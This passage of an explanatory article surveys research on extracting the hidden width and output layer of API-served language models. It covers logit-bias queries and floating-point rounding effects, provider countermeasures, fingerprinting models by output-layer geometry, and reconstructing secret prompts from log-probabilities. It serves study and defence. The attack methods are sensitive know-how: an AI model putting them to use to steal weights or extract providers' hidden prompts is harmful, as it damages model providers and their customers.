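| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
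| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada, the attack took fewer than 2 million queries to find h and fewer than 20 million to recover the layer. Finding h takes fewer queries because the attacker needs only slightly more than h logits per prompt, not logits for the whole vocabulary. The researchers did not extract the layers marked as estimates, to protect the weights.

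Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Because model widths are usually powers of two, they guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that about 500 corrupted outputs had added spurious dimensions. The guess is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the model's width.

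They also showed that after the attack, getting all the logits of a new output takes fewer calls. Once an outsider knows the h-dimensional space, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image, she needs only h logits of a new output to compute the rest. In the example, the logits of A and B determine those of C, D and E. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this would cut the number of calls per output from about 20,000 to about 800.

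### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. In OpenAI's API, logit bias still affects which token the model picks but no longer changes the returned log-probabilities. Posts in two threads on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now* and *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, date the change to 3 or 4 March 2024.

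This made the attack require more queries but did not prevent it. At temperature zero, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it instead of the token with the highest logit. The bias required equals the gap between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this search, which tests many tokens at once, takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when bias and log-probabilities can be used together.

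Removing logit bias would stop these attacks, but developers use it to block unwanted words. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the provider instead disguise h by adding extra columns to W and multiplying them by random noise. In their test, this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide. A model could also use an output layer without the narrow hidden vector. Designers have had little reason to change the layer to improve the top answer, since *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that even a model with h = 2 can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision. The paper argues that the narrow layer does more harm during training.

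### What current interfaces still expose

Providers of closed models now give less access to log-probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still offers them, and only for a handful of models. Chauvin and colleagues got log-probabilities from OpenRouter endpoints, but these include hosts of open-weight models, whose output layers anyone can download.

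OpenAI's support for log-probabilities has also been erratic. In a forum thread from spring 2026, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in their own tests. Requests for more than one alternative token failed on some of these models, and other GPT-5 models rejected log-probabilities as unsupported with reasoning. Even a list of 20 alternatives isn't enough for the simple attack, which needs log-probabilities for the same h or more tokens on every prompt, because the listed tokens change from prompt to prompt.

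Some models still accept logit biases, and an OpenAI help page still documents the range from −100 to 100. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that a service that accepts such biases and returns only the chosen token can leak more than Carlini and colleagues assumed. In exact arithmetic, neither the chosen tokens nor log-probabilities can reveal an offset shared by all the logits. But computers round more coarsely above each power of two, so the chosen tokens can reveal this offset.

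Suppose the top two logits are 30 and 28, and the attacker adds 2 to the first and about 4.0000014 to the second. Both sums round to 32, so the service has to break a tie and may return either token. If the logits are 29.875 and 27.875 instead, the gap between them is still 2, but the sums stay just below 32, where 32-bit floating-point numbers are closer together. The second sum then remains larger after rounding, and the second token wins.

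The common level matters because differences between logits determine the rows of W only relative to their average. Chen and Gong also recovered that average, which gave them the complete output layer, up to G, of a model with 512 tokens and h = 64. They needed about 14,300 token choices per prompt and at least 96 prompts, or roughly 1.4 million choices in total. More than 98% of these were used in the ordinary search for differences. At the same rate per logit, a model with 100,000 tokens and h = 4,096 would require about 11 billion choices, or about 1.5 billion with Carlini and colleagues' faster search.

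Chen and Gong ran these tests on their own servers, not on commercial services, and kept the running conditions fixed. When they changed the batch size, the logits also changed slightly, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs of logits differed. A provider can hide the common level by subtracting the highest logit from all of them before adding the biases. This still exposes the differences between logits, so it doesn't stop the older attack.

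### Identifying a model by its output layer

The space that a model's logits span can also serve as a fingerprint. Suppose a customer of the five-token model later receives the logits 1, 1, 2, −1 and −3. When A and B are both 1, the old W gives −2 for both D and E, so the output layer must have changed. If she instead receives 1, 1, 2, −2 and −2, the output fits the old W, even if the same prompt used to give different logits.

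Log-probability tracking detects both kinds of change but can't tell them apart. In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues propose the following reading:

| Logits for a fixed prompt | Space they span | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the output layer alone |
| Changed | Changed by a low-rank amount | LoRA update |
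| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

This would help with the false suspicions that a new system prompt raises, since a prompt can't change the output layer. But it can't distinguish a new prompt from a backdoor in the earlier layers. Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for LoRA to future work. Their experiment covers the last row. An output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model fitted that checkpoint's space, but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. The space is therefore better suited to fingerprinting for integrity than for ownership.

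A dishonest provider could also forge the match. After collecting enough outputs from the genuine model, it can adjust another model's log-probabilities so that they lie in the right space. Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 paper therefore uses a stricter condition. Most language models normalise the hidden vector before the output layer, which puts it on a sphere, and W stretches that sphere into an ellipse. If the five-token model scaled its hidden vectors to length 1, the logits of A and B would satisfy

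z_A² + z_B² = 1

Logits of 0.6 and 0.8 satisfy this. Logits of 0.6 and 0.6 don't, even if C, D and E match them perfectly.

The test used outputs from four open-weight models, with each output adjusted to lie in the other models' spaces. Each output fit the model that produced it several orders of magnitude more closely than it fit any other. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

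Forging the ellipse is much harder because an attacker has to fit about h²/2 unknowns, and the computing time grows as h⁶. Buying the necessary outputs alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo prices. Finlayson and colleagues fitted the ellipse of a model with h = 64 and extrapolated that fitting one for a 70-billion-weight model would take thousands of years. They don't rule out a faster method, and a provider could still replay stored genuine outputs.

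The checker needs the output layer's parameters, and one proposal is for providers to share them with a trusted third party. The checker also needs many log-probabilities for each answer, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an audit of model substitution, notes that almost no provider returns all of them. Geometric identification is therefore better established on open models than on the closed services where customers most need it. Someone who has the weights can use more of the network, as *TokenPrint* (2026) does by passing hidden vectors from several depths through the output layer and comparing the tokens that score highest.

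### The weights that stay hidden

The output layer is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 7B it has 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total, and in LLaMA 65B it has about 0.4% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their attack to the layer before it, because the rest of the network is nonlinear.

The attack does reveal a few facts about the model's design. The hidden dimension roughly indicates the model's size, although a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, can be much larger than its width suggests. The singular values can also show which type of normalisation the model uses. With LayerNorm, a common type, the hidden vectors span one fewer dimension after the attacker subtracts their average. Carlini and colleagues found this drop in ada and babbage.

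Log-probabilities also carry information about the prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that about h log-probabilities determine the hidden vector up to a linear transformation, which helps an attacker reconstruct a provider's secret prompt. This works on one answer at a time and reveals nothing more about the weights.

An outsider may be able to copy more of a model's behaviour than of its weights. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices from logits for many prompts and many possible responses, and found that these matrices too have approximately low rank. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts.
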